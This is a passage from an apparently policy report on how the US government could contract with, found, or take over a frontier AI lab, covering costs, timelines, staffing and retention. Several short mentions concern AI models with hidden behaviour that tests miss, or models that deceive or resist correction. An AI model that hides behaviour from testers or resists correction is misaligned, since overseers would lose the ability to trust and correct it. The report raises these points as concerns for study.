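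Strict security would slow the work. At Hanford, managers told engineers what to do but not why, and the parties admitted in their 1943 memorandum that secrecy had hurt both speed and quality. AI researchers who could not see each other's results would waste computing time repeating failed experiments. It might be better to guard the building and the weights closely but let cleared researchers talk freely inside.

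The lab would probably ask for an indemnity like DuPont's, in case the model caused a disaster. A 1958 law lets the government protect contractors against unusually hazardous risks. But a lab with complete protection would have less reason to be careful, so the indemnity should exclude deliberate misconduct and anything the lab did after officials had told it to stop.

Limits on commercial use are the hardest term to settle. Sematech, a chip research consortium founded in 1987, had a budget of $200 million a year, split between its 14 member companies and the Pentagon. It could not sell semiconductor products. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* proposes a similar ban for a national AI consortium. This could work for shared research on security or testing. It would be a poor fit for a consortium that trained a frontier model, because the labs would recover their costs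 by selling access to the model. The contract could instead let the labs sell a version that the government had tested, with the most dangerous abilities removed. But the contract could not stop researchers from applying what they had learned to their next commercial project.

### Where contracts fail

The government often cannot tell whether a contractor is doing good work. At Hanford it relied on the University of Chicago to review DuPont's work. The university knew the physics better than DuPont did and had no plutonium plant of its own. An AI project would struggle to find a comparable reviewer, because most people who know enough work for the lab or its rivals.

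Critics of outsourcing argue that it drains the government of the knowledge it needs to supervise contractors. Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, answers that the Department of Energy has worked with contractors on supercomputers for decades without losing that knowledge. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, also doubts that the government could hire enough experts to do without contractors. The point about hiring seems right, but the supercomputer example is less convincing, because officials can check a supercomputer's speed with a standard test and have no such test for whether a lab is holding back its best ideas.

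The government struggles to control costs even in work it knows well. GAO found in 2019 that auditors had failed to check more than $3.4 billion of subcontract costs over ten years at the Department of Energy's contractors. For years the department had relied mainly on the contractors' own auditors. The department's inspector general then took over the audits. It estimated in 2021 that they would cost $18.7 million a year, but later raised the estimate to $43.7 million.

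The department has also tried dividing its nuclear cleanup work into smaller orders. Costs on those orders have grown by more than $500 million since 2020, and the department could not fully explain why, according to Legis1's summary of a July 2026 GAO report. Fixed prices help only if someone can estimate the cost properly. GAO found in 2025 that contractors building nuclear weapons facilities had no reliable estimates for their fixed-price subcontracts, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2025).

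Starting small would limit the damage. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the US, its allies and companies begin a joint frontier project with a pilot and increase investment gradually as they learn from it. But while a government waited for the pilot's results, private labs could train the model it wanted.

Once the project depends on one supplier, the government has trouble enforcing the contract's terms. Lockwood asked in 2024 when a major technology firm had ever withheld critical products over a disagreement with the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 came fairly close, although the company never cut off the military. A contract for a new model could settle the permitted uses in advance, at least until renewal.

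Either side can refuse to renew a contract, and in Britain the government did. Contractors had run the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, since 1993, and a private consortium won a 25-year contract in 1999. In July 2019 the Ministry of Defence used a clause that let it consider other arrangements before the contract expired. The defence secretary told Parliament that the contractors had brought stability but that AWE would return to direct government ownership (Wallace 2020), which it did on July 1, 2021.

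The legal change was fairly simple. The ministry owned the sites, while AWE plc employed the workforce and held the nuclear licenses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes this arrangement as still in place. The government took over the company, so the staff kept the same employer, and it recruited a new chair and board. But the union Prospect's *Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles* (2021) complained that management had failed to consult staff properly. *No Go for GOCO*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argued that the old model had clear flaws but that public ownership would not guarantee improvement.

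A contract with an AI lab could copy the useful part of this structure. The lab would put the project's staff, code and leases into a separate company, which the state could take over when the contract ended. The takeover would be riskier than it was at AWE, because AI researchers have many more places to work than warhead designers do.

### How likely forecasters think a government project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants assumed that an American project would build, by the end of 2035, the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. They estimated the chance that the US government would lead that project. To count as leading it, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and also acquire the finished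 model.

Their average estimate was 34 percent. They divided it among five forms:

| Form of project | Chance | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% | The government need not choose one winner | Rivals may not work well together |
| Single private contractor | 9% | The lab would get funding and perhaps legal protection | Congress may be slow to provide money |
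| Government lab | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the researchers | Government labs are far behind in compute and talent |
| Nationalization during the project | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action | Employees might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one lab | 3% | A military rival could make a breakthrough | The labs already want to build the system |

The two forms that depend most on cooperation account for 23 of the 34 points. This total slightly overstates support for voluntary contracts, because any project with at least two labs counted as a consortium, even if the government had seized one of them.

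Participants who thought a government project more likely mostly cited competition with China. Four of those who doubted it thought the system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organize one. Four also expected officials to prefer a supporting role, for example because they favored free markets or lacked expertise. If the government did lead, the group put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46 percent.

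The 34 percent is a very rough number. Participants gave ranges that they were 90 percent confident would contain the estimate of an ideal, fully informed forecaster, and these averaged 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent, and discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

The organizers gave participants data on 35 American innovations, but the data did not settle whether to expect a government-led project. The government had led 78 percent of the very large projects but only 23 percent of the notable AI developments. A statistical tool that weighted all five categories of innovation equally gave a 59 percent chance of a government-led project, while the forecasting site Metaculus gave 13 percent for a similar question.

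Three participants thought the government would probably acquire such a system only after a company had built it, once officials understood its importance. The definition of a government-led project also leaves out this fairly likely outcome, so the chance that the government ends up with the model is higher than 34 percent.

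## Starting a new government lab

A government that founds its own lab has no shareholders to pay or contractor to supervise, but it starts without a model. DeepSeek, the fastest newcomer of recent years, took about 18 months to get close to the frontier. xAI took more than two years and Anthropic more than three. A US government lab would probably need at least three and a half years, because it would hire and build more slowly.

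### From an appropriation to a competitive model

The lab would first need legal authority and money. The Department of Energy can already pay for AI research, but a lab that spent $10 billion a year would need its own appropriation. The department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, gives an idea of the usual pace. *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that applications opened in March 2026 and the department chose the first projects in July. That was eight months after the launch, even though the program didn't require a new agency, and the department still had to negotiate each award.

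Hiring could begin once the money arrived. Federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a top-secret clearance took about eight months in early 2025. New staff could do unclassified work while they waited for clearance.

The lab could rent compute while it builds its own data centers. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, as described in *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), xAI's two main data centers came online in 122 and 91 days and together provide about a gigawatt. xAI put the first one in an empty factory in Memphis and ran gas turbines on the site before the grid could supply enough power. Nearby residents objected to the pollution. A federal lab would normally have to complete an environmental review first.

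A gigawatt data center often takes one to three years to build, and a new grid connection can take longer. In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, as one of four sites for AI data centers. It chose a developer for that site a year later, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

While builders worked on the site, researchers could collect and clean training data and run small experiments on rented chips. They would train many small models, changing one thing at a time, and fit curves to the results to predict how a much larger model would perform. The predictions must be reliable because a full training run costs too much to repeat. Arcee AI, an American startup, spent six months on progressively larger runs, working up to a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns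 in training), according to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*.

The full training run usually takes one to four months. DeepSeek needed less than two for the model behind its 2025 breakthrough. The resulting model predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, the lab shows the model examples of good answers and then has it practice on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing working code. The lab then runs safety tests. OpenAI spent about six months on this stage with GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, but labs now release improved versions much faster.

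The durations below are rough estimates for a well-funded federal lab.

| Step | Time | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority and money | 9 months | Very little, since the other steps need the money |
| Hiring a core team | 6 months | Chip orders and construction |
| Getting chips | 9 months | Hiring and construction |
| Data center and power | 24 months | Everything up to the full training run |
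| Preparing data | 6 months | Small experiments |
| Small experiments | 9 months | Construction |
| Full training run | 3 months | Experiments for the next model |
| Post-training and testing | 4 months | Experiments for the next model |

One after another, these steps would take 70 months. Overlapping them saves more than two years. If the lab waited for its own data center, the time to a first model would be:

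9 + 24 + 3 + 4 = 40 months

If it rented compute for the full run as well, construction would no longer hold it up, and the time would be:

9 + 6 + 9 + 3 + 4 = 31 months

A new lab's first model is rarely competitive. xAI released its first model, Grok 1, eight months after the company started, and needed another 20 months to catch up with the leading labs. Even if the government lab needed only one more generation, which would take about a year, it would take about 43 months in total to produce a competitive model with rented compute.

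### How long the newcomers took

| Developer | Founded | Money | Best position relative to the frontier | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Several billion dollars raised by early 2024 | About level with OpenAI in March 2024, after 3 years | At or near the front |
| xAI | March 2023 | $20.4 billion of capital spending from January 2025 to March 2026 | About level in July 2025, after 28 months | Level with OpenAI in August, then behind again |
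| DeepSeek | July 2023 | $5.6 million for one training run, total undisclosed | About two months behind in January 2025, after 18 months | Behind, with strong Chinese rivals |
| Meta's superintelligence lab | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a stake in one supplier, plus pay and compute | Close behind in August 2026, after about 13 months | Back among the leading developers |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | $1.03 billion raised | None yet | No public model by October |
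| Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon) | 2020 | Perhaps $14 million to $28 million for its largest training run | Among the best open models in 2023, after 3 years | Mostly small models |

Elon Musk founded xAI on March 9, 2023, with 11 researchers, several formerly at Google DeepMind, according to Quartz. The company spent $12.7 billion on capital investment in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). Grok 4 put xAI at or near the front of the field in July 2025, but the company then fell behind.

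SpaceXAI caught back up with the leading labs in August 2026 with Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave the model 61 points on its index, level with OpenAI's best and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 (*Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026). Grok 4.3 had scored 38. By late November, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had passed Grok 4.6. A government that caught up would have to keep spending at this rate to stay at the frontier.

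Meta's new lab made up ground faster, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) ranked both companies among the elite again. But Meta was rebuilding, and it already had experienced researchers, huge data centers and several generations of its own models. The 13 months it took show how quickly a rich company can reorganize, but they are little help in estimating how long an agency with none of those things would need.

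DeepSeek also had a head start because the hedge fund that owns it had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before founding it. The widely cited $5.6 million covers only the final training run of one model and leaves out staff, failed experiments and the purchase of chips. A government starting a lab would need to budget far more than that.

Anthropic is the most successful startup founded by people who left a leading lab, but it started when frontier models were far cheaper. More recent founders have a harder task. AMI Labs, co-founded by former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, had released no public model by October 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. David Silver, who left Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, and FutureSearch's median forecast for his lab to have a frontier model is 2036. A billion dollars would pay for about a tenth of a gigawatt of computing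 capacity for a year at the price Microsoft got from IREN, so both founders are betting on new methods.

The closest precedent for a state lab is the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which is funded by the government of the United Arab Emirates. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, trained on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Training took about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million to $28 million at $2 to $4 an hour. The model was one of the best that anyone could download, but weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The institute has since concentrated on small models that are cheap to run. Its government had plenty of money and could act quickly, so a state lab might fall behind for reasons other than slow procurement.

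These cases probably make catching up look easier than it is, because people remember the companies that managed it. Inflection AI raised about $1.5 billion but still hadn't caught up by March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff.

### Pay, hiring and buying

Most federal professionals can earn no more than $197,200 in basic pay in 2026. The top rate for senior scientists and executives is $228,000. Agencies can seek approval to pay a limited number of people in critical jobs up to $253,100, and only the president can approve more. Bonuses don't help much, because a general limit on total yearly pay defers most amounts above $253,100 to a later year.

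In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one AI manager at Apple more than $200 million over several years. A federal employee earning the annual pay limit of $253,100 would need about 790 years to make that much. Such offers are rare, but an ordinary researcher at a leading lab can earn several times the federal limit, mostly in stock, which a government lab can't offer.

Congress could exempt the lab from the pay limits, as it has done for some financial regulators. A contractor could also run the lab, as is the case at most of the national laboratories. But the government normally reimburses contractors for each employee's pay only up to a cap, which was $671,000 in 2025. Agency heads can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and a contractor-run AI lab would need many of these exceptions.

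Besides salary, conflict-of-interest and citizenship rules are obstacles to hiring. Federal employees cannot work on matters that affect companies whose shares they own, so a researcher from Anthropic would usually have to sell stock or get a waiver. Most federal jobs also require citizenship. Meta recruited the first group for its new lab within weeks, largely because its chief executive could call people and approve offers himself.

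The government buys slowly, too. It normally has to hold a competition for a large order, and a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide. Congress or the president could waive some of these rules during a declared emergency, but a lab that depended on waivers for years would have trouble planning.

### What the Genesis Mission is building

The Genesis Mission, the US government's largest civilian AI program, is meant to double American scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026), which is a different goal from a frontier lab's. In July 2026, more than 15 agencies committed over $5 billion to it (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The program's challenges include work on childhood cancer, the power grid, nuclear weapon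 parts and 150 petabytes of space data.

According to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026), the $5 billion funds 278 projects chosen from more than 5,000 applications. But those projects share only a little over $250 million of Department of Energy money, AIP reported, or about $900,000 each on average. The largest gets $60 million over three years to speed up nuclear power. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). By October the number of projects had reached 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

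Other agencies account for most of the $5 billion. GovConWire lists $380 million from the National Science Foundation for 20 automated laboratories and more than $1.3 billion that the Pentagon planned for fiscal 2027. As of July, Congress had not yet provided the fiscal 2027 money.

Private companies supply much of the AI. In October, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The total is almost ten times what the department is spending on the first 278 projects. Credits let scientists use the companies' models but don't give the government the weights.

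The program does include a large model. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, listed frontier models tailored to science among its goals, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The main one so far is Genesis-Science-1, with about a trillion parameters. The startup Arcee secured the compute and trains the model, which is most of what a frontier lab does, while the department's scientists choose problems, provide data and test the results. Arcee promised in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) to release the weights openly by the end of 2026. The national laboratories could then keep a version for years and run it on their own machines.

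The government's own machines are also much smaller than a frontier lab's. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is getting two AI supercomputers. The first, Equinox, will have 10,000 Nvidia chips, according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, and the second, Solstice, is supposed to have 100,000. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes both as in early development. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, Equinox would draw 20 megawatts. xAI's two main data centers have about 50 times as much power.

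Genesis has already caused an argument over money. According to Zhang, Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. A frontier lab costing $10 billion a year would exceed the annual budget of the department's Office of Science, so scientists would have much more reason to fight it.

### Starting from someone else's model

A state lab could save years by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came just behind Grok 4.6 on Artificial Analysis' index in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* measured the average gap from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it calculated how long ago the best model of any kind had last been no better than that day's best open-weight model. SemiAnalysis found that open models have caught up with each new generation of AI in half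 the time they took for the previous one.

A lab that is four months behind the leader may need more than four months to catch up. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level). Suppose the leader scores 60 and gains 2 points a month, while a follower scores 52 and gains 1. The backward-looking gap is four months, because the leader scored 52 four months ago. But the follower needs eight months to reach 60, and by then the leader scores 76.

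Epoch's number is based on past data. A government can use it to estimate how good a model it could have on the first day, which is very useful for access, but not how soon its own lab could take the lead.

The best open-weight models are also mostly Chinese. A US agency would worry that the developer had trained its model to have hidden behavior that tests might miss, and the developer could stop publishing new versions. The Department of Energy has asked outside organizations for open-weight base models with a transparent history. A lab that only adapts such models gets little of the practice with full training runs that it would need to build its own frontier model.

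A second shortcut is distillation. The lab sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get those answers in the first place. But the leading companies forbid customers to build competing models this way, so a US government lab would have to buy permission or risk being sued for breach of contract.

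Epoch AI describes three ways for a lab with little compute to narrow the gap with leading labs: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Only inventing better methods could put the lab ahead. Distillation would therefore suit a government that wants a good model under its own control, but one that wants to lead would still need researchers who can make new discoveries.

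### When AI does the research

The third shortcut is to buy AI agents that write code and run experiments. They could partly make up for the government's trouble with hiring, since agents don't need security clearances or stock compensation. The leading labs already rely on them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling about every month. This figure measures use, so research has not necessarily sped up at the same rate.

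Agents could make catching up faster or slower, depending on who gets the better ones. Let G be how far the new lab is behind, in months of progress at the leaders' old pace. Let a be the leaders' speed and b the new lab's speed, both relative to that pace. The catch-up time T is then:

T = G ÷ (b − a)

Suppose the new lab starts 24 months behind, and the leaders move at speed 1 while the new lab moves at speed 3 because it can copy known results. It catches up in 12 months. If AI doubles both speeds, it catches up in 6. But if the leaders' unreleased models double their speed while commercial models raise the new lab's speed only to 3.5, it needs 16 months. If the new lab is never faster than the leaders, it never catches up.

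The evidence on which case is closer to reality is mixed. *Plotting AI model release cadence* found that data to June 2026 supported business professor Ethan Mollick's claim that releases were speeding up only at Anthropic and OpenAI. But two months later, xAI released Grok 4.6 just over a month after Grok 4.5 and drew level with OpenAI, at least for a while. The number of releases is also a weak measure, because a company can split one improvement into several releases.

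A new state lab would probably face a longer wait. Its rivals choose which models to sell and when, so it would usually be doing research with weaker agents than theirs. It would also need compute to run the agents and test their ideas. The government could negotiate access to unreleased models, which might well shorten the wait instead, but the lab would then depend on the companies it was supposed to replace.

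### The case for a public lab

Some supporters want a public lab even if private labs stay ahead. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, propose that the government build data centers, train its own models, organize public data and hire AI experts. Private companies would continue to operate, under stricter regulation.

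Some proponents of a new government lab argue that a government with its own model could keep working if a supplier refused to serve it or had a conflict of interest. They point to Elon Musk's control over Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's army uses. They also think that staff who build AI themselves would be better at judging what companies offer, and that a public alternative would push suppliers to charge less and deliver on time. On safety, they would rather have publicly accountable officials than company engineers be the first to encounter a dangerous new ability.

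Lockwood rejects nearly all of this. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public-spirited staff to cost less, which Lockwood calls absurd for AI. He argues that the government would have to offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people, or the people it trained would leave for companies, and that most of the money would go to duplicating existing infrastructure. He concludes that a parallel effort to train frontier models makes no sense, even for safety research, and that the government should build trust with the companies instead. He also doubts that public ownership would keep out powerful private interests, given how American campaigns raise money.

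Lockwood is convincing on the cost of matching the frontier, but a state lab could provide several of the benefits without matching it. Staff who had trained a model a year behind the best could judge a contractor's claims much better than officials who had never trained one. They could also study how models deceive or resist correction, though they might miss dangers that appear only in the strongest models.

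The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthens the argument for independence, because it showed that a supplier and the government can disagree over basic terms. But it weakens the argument about competition, because the Pentagon moved most of its AI work to other companies within months, so it already had alternatives. A modest public lab could be a useful backup if all the companies refused the same request. However, some people would see such a refusal as a valuable check on the government, and a public lab would remove that check.

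Cost matters less for a lab of this kind. A team of 200 people at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, and 50 megawatts of compute at Microsoft's price would add about $485 million. The government would pay less than $600 million a year for expertise and a fallback model, with no guarantee that the lab would lead the field.

### Countries without a frontier lab

Most governments have no domestic frontier lab to buy or seize. They could offer to buy an American one, but the US government could block the sale on national security grounds. They can also pay for access to existing models, use open-weight models, invest in foreign labs or build something themselves.

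Independence is a stronger reason for US allies to start a government lab than it is for the United States. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, allied governments had no say in the decision. A model running on their own machines would have kept working, even if it was several months behind the frontier. Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing center released one such model, Apertus, in September 2025. It was much less capable than the best models, but they published its weights, training data and methods.

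The United Arab Emirates has combined several of these options. Besides developing Falcon, it is hosting a large data center project with OpenAI, and its state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But the chips in its data centers need American export licenses. A smaller country could pool money with its neighbors for a shared lab, though the members would have to agree on where to put it and who could use the model first.

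## Whether the staff and their know-how would stay

Taking over an existing lab saves the years it would take to build a new one, but only if the people who would build the next model stay. The state can appoint the managers if it owns the shares, and run the current model if it has the weights, but the researchers can still resign. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, where courts refuse to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

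Giving the lab's code and research records to another team might not help much, because a training method designed around one lab's models may not work on another's.

### A former employee's scenario

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* describes in detail how a takeover could go wrong. jhallard, who spent a few years in a technical job at a frontier lab, published the essay after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026. It is a thought experiment with invented specifics, so it shows how a takeover might fail but not how likely failure is.

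The argument starts from the claim that nobody has a formula for training a frontier model. Labs choose many settings partly by guesswork, and the results often surprise the researchers. A few researchers with unusually good judgment can therefore determine whether a lab leads or falls behind. By jhallard's guess, a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Many of the best already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so they can afford to leave a job they dislike.

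In the scenario, the government first forces Anthropic to supply its existing model without the usual restrictions. Competitors soon sell better models, so the government demands the newest one. But that model refuses some military and surveillance requests, because the lab trained it to. After a legal fight, the lab has to retrain it.

Nobody has resigned yet, but the retraining takes twice as long as usual. People stop working late and write memos to protect themselves. Officials don't notice, because the staff still deliver the model.

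Then three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with researchers who work on making models behave as intended. Their teams need new leaders, who must learn fragile systems that their predecessors left mostly undocumented. This delays even projects that have nothing to do with the government.

Investors worry about further interference, and the lab struggles to raise money for its compute contracts. The government guarantees the contracts in return for board seats and more classified work, which divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. The stock falls, so employees who joined for the money leave too. By the end, the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

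Later events contradict parts of the essay. Investors valued Anthropic far more highly in November than in May, even though the Pentagon blacklisted it and the president talked in June about taking stakes in the labs. Meta was back among the leading developers by August, although the essay uses it as an example of a company that hired expensive researchers and still could not catch up. The essay's central claim remains untested, because no American lab has publicly retrained a model under a government order.

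### How many people leave after an acquisition

Companies often buy startups to get their employees, so researchers can measure how many stay. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US Census data to follow about 230,000 employees who came with 3,700 high-tech startups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. It compared them with people the same buyers hired normally in the same year, matched by earnings, age and gender. It excluded founders, the earliest employees and anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters.

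In the first year after the purchase, 34 percent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 percent of the normal hires. Kim argues that more acquired employees left because, unlike normal hires, they had not chosen their new employer. The gap narrowed over the next two years, which suggests that people who dislike a new owner tend to realize it quickly.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If 34 percent left, it would lose about 1,800 people, compared with about 640 at the rate for normal hires. This is only a rough guide, because the startups in the study brought their buyers an average of 62 employees each, while a lab of Anthropic's size could keep its own offices, managers and habits.

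But a government might do worse than the average buyer. Kim rated each company by how often people who left it moved to young firms rather than established ones. Acquired employees were much more likely to leave when their old employer rated higher than the new one, and a federal department would presumably rate very low. Buyers got better at keeping people despite this gap as they made more acquisitions, but the federal government has almost no experience buying technology startups.

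The people who leave also tend to be the ones a buyer most wants. *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) compared more than 30 million resumes with two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies. Acquired employees left at a much higher rate than similar people the buyer had hired directly. The difference grew with seniority and education, and departures were highest in critical jobs, including technical ones. Kim also cites research in which teams of inventors performed worse for years after losing a member. This supports jhallard's claim that a few departures can slow the people who remain.

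Census data do not show who resigned and who was fired, so some of the 34 percent may be people the buyer did not want. Kim found that departing acquired employees were about as likely to become unemployed as other departing employees.

The published version of the research, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), found a smaller gap when the founders stayed, when employees had worked at the startup for longer, and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. A state that bought a lab could arrange for the founders to stay and keep the lab separate, but it would have to give up some of the control it had paid for.

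### What happened at OpenAI and xAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it would have lost almost all of the company's staff if it had stood by its decision.

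The employees were in an unusually strong position. They had a job offer from a company with plenty of chips, and the firing endangered a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. They also never had to carry out their threat to leave. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, but reportedly only about a dozen resigned. Google still decided not to renew the contract.

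The merger of xAI and SpaceX in February 2026 is closer to a takeover, although Elon Musk controlled both companies. Four of Musk's 11 xAI co-founders left before the merger. The other seven left within eight weeks of it, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that about a dozen senior engineers had also left by mid-March. The Information later counted more than 50 departures among researchers and engineers working on xAI's Grok models.

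Some of these departures came in clusters, as in jhallard's scenario. After the head of pre-training (the first stage of building a model) left, others on the team followed. dev.ua reported that employees began to question whether the company still wanted to build advanced models. At least seven people joined Thinking Machines, a rival startup.

It is hard to say how much of this the merger caused. Fortune (2026) described the number of exits as unusual even for AI, but said the reasons were unclear. The Information's total includes layoffs and firings, and some people left because of the extreme working hours. Musk said in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and would be rebuilt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Some founders may have left because the work was going badly.

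Yet in August, Grok 4.6 drew level with OpenAI's best model on one widely used index. A lab can apparently lose all its founding researchers and still return to the frontier, at least for a while, if it has enough chips and money. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, as part of Musk's recovery plan, and Musk told its staff around August 15 that xAI had "fallen behind", according to *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). A government would need much longer to approve a purchase like that.

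Some researchers leave labs over safety concerns. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports said. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. These resignations are evidence that some staff will give up very well-paid jobs on principle, but they do not show how such people would react to a government owner.

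### The cost of keeping people

Anthropic's staff own a great deal of stock that they have not yet earned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) took the numbers from the final prospectus. Employees had 1.03 billion stock units that would become shares only if they kept working there. They also had options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average of $2.91 each. At the December 4 price of $114.44:

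Stock units: 1.03 billion × $114.44 = about $117 billion

Options: 1.77 billion × ($114.44 − $2.91) = about $198 billion

The stock units alone average about $22 million per employee, though they are surely not spread evenly.

A state that bought the whole firm would not pay for these awards twice, since the fully diluted price already includes them. If it paid for everything on the day of the purchase, though, it would make thousands of people rich and remove their main financial reason to stay. It could instead convert the unvested units into cash, payable on the original vesting dates, so that anyone who left early would lose the rest.

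The stock market listing has already weakened this hold. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put the maximum at 315 million shares, including those of former employees and some directors. These shares were worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price. Insiders can sell about another 1.3 billion shares in stages between December 15 and February 2, so more of the staff will be able to afford to quit the longer a government waits.

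Employees would also lose the chance of their stock doubling, so the state would have to offer something in its place. The table's four-year payment period and the $3 million and $10 million figures are assumptions. The $300 million figure is the top of the range that Meta has reportedly offered researchers over four years, according to The Next Web.

| What the state pays for | Calculation | Cost over four years |
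|---|---|---|
| Unvested stock units, converted to cash | 1.03 billion × $114.44 | $117 billion, already in the purchase price |
| New awards for all staff | 5,300 × $3 million × 4 | $64 billion |
| New awards for core researchers only | 300 × $10 million × 4 | $12 billion |
| Meta's highest reported offer for the same researchers | 300 × $300 million | $90 billion |

Paying core researchers $10 million a year would add only about 0.5 percent to Anthropic's net price of $2.46 trillion, so the money is a smaller obstacle than the political difficulty of paying public employees so much. The state would have to keep the lab as a separate company, because federal pay limits would otherwise rule out salaries this high.

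Retention pay may only delay departures. In Kim's study, the highest earners began leaving at an elevated rate only in the second year after a purchase, possibly because they were waiting for their first large block of stock. A bonus also can't make anyone work hard, since, as jhallard put it, "you can't force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week."

A compulsory taking could leave employees worse off than a purchase. Unvested stock is a promise that depends on future work, so a court might not count it as property the government has to pay for. Congress could avoid the problem by providing for staff awards in the law authorizing the takeover.

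### Clearances and foreign researchers

If the government classified a lab's research, much of the staff could no longer do it, because normally only US citizens can get a security clearance. Labs do not publish their researchers' nationalities, but MacroPolo, a think tank, studied where leading AI researchers had earned their first degrees. Of those working at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had earned them in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures do not show how many lab researchers would be ineligible, because they include researchers at universities, and many people who studied in China have since become US citizens.

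US citizens with family or financial ties to China could also face a longer check or a refusal. Harris and Harris warn that China's government also recruits spies among such citizens, so investigators would look closely at those ties.

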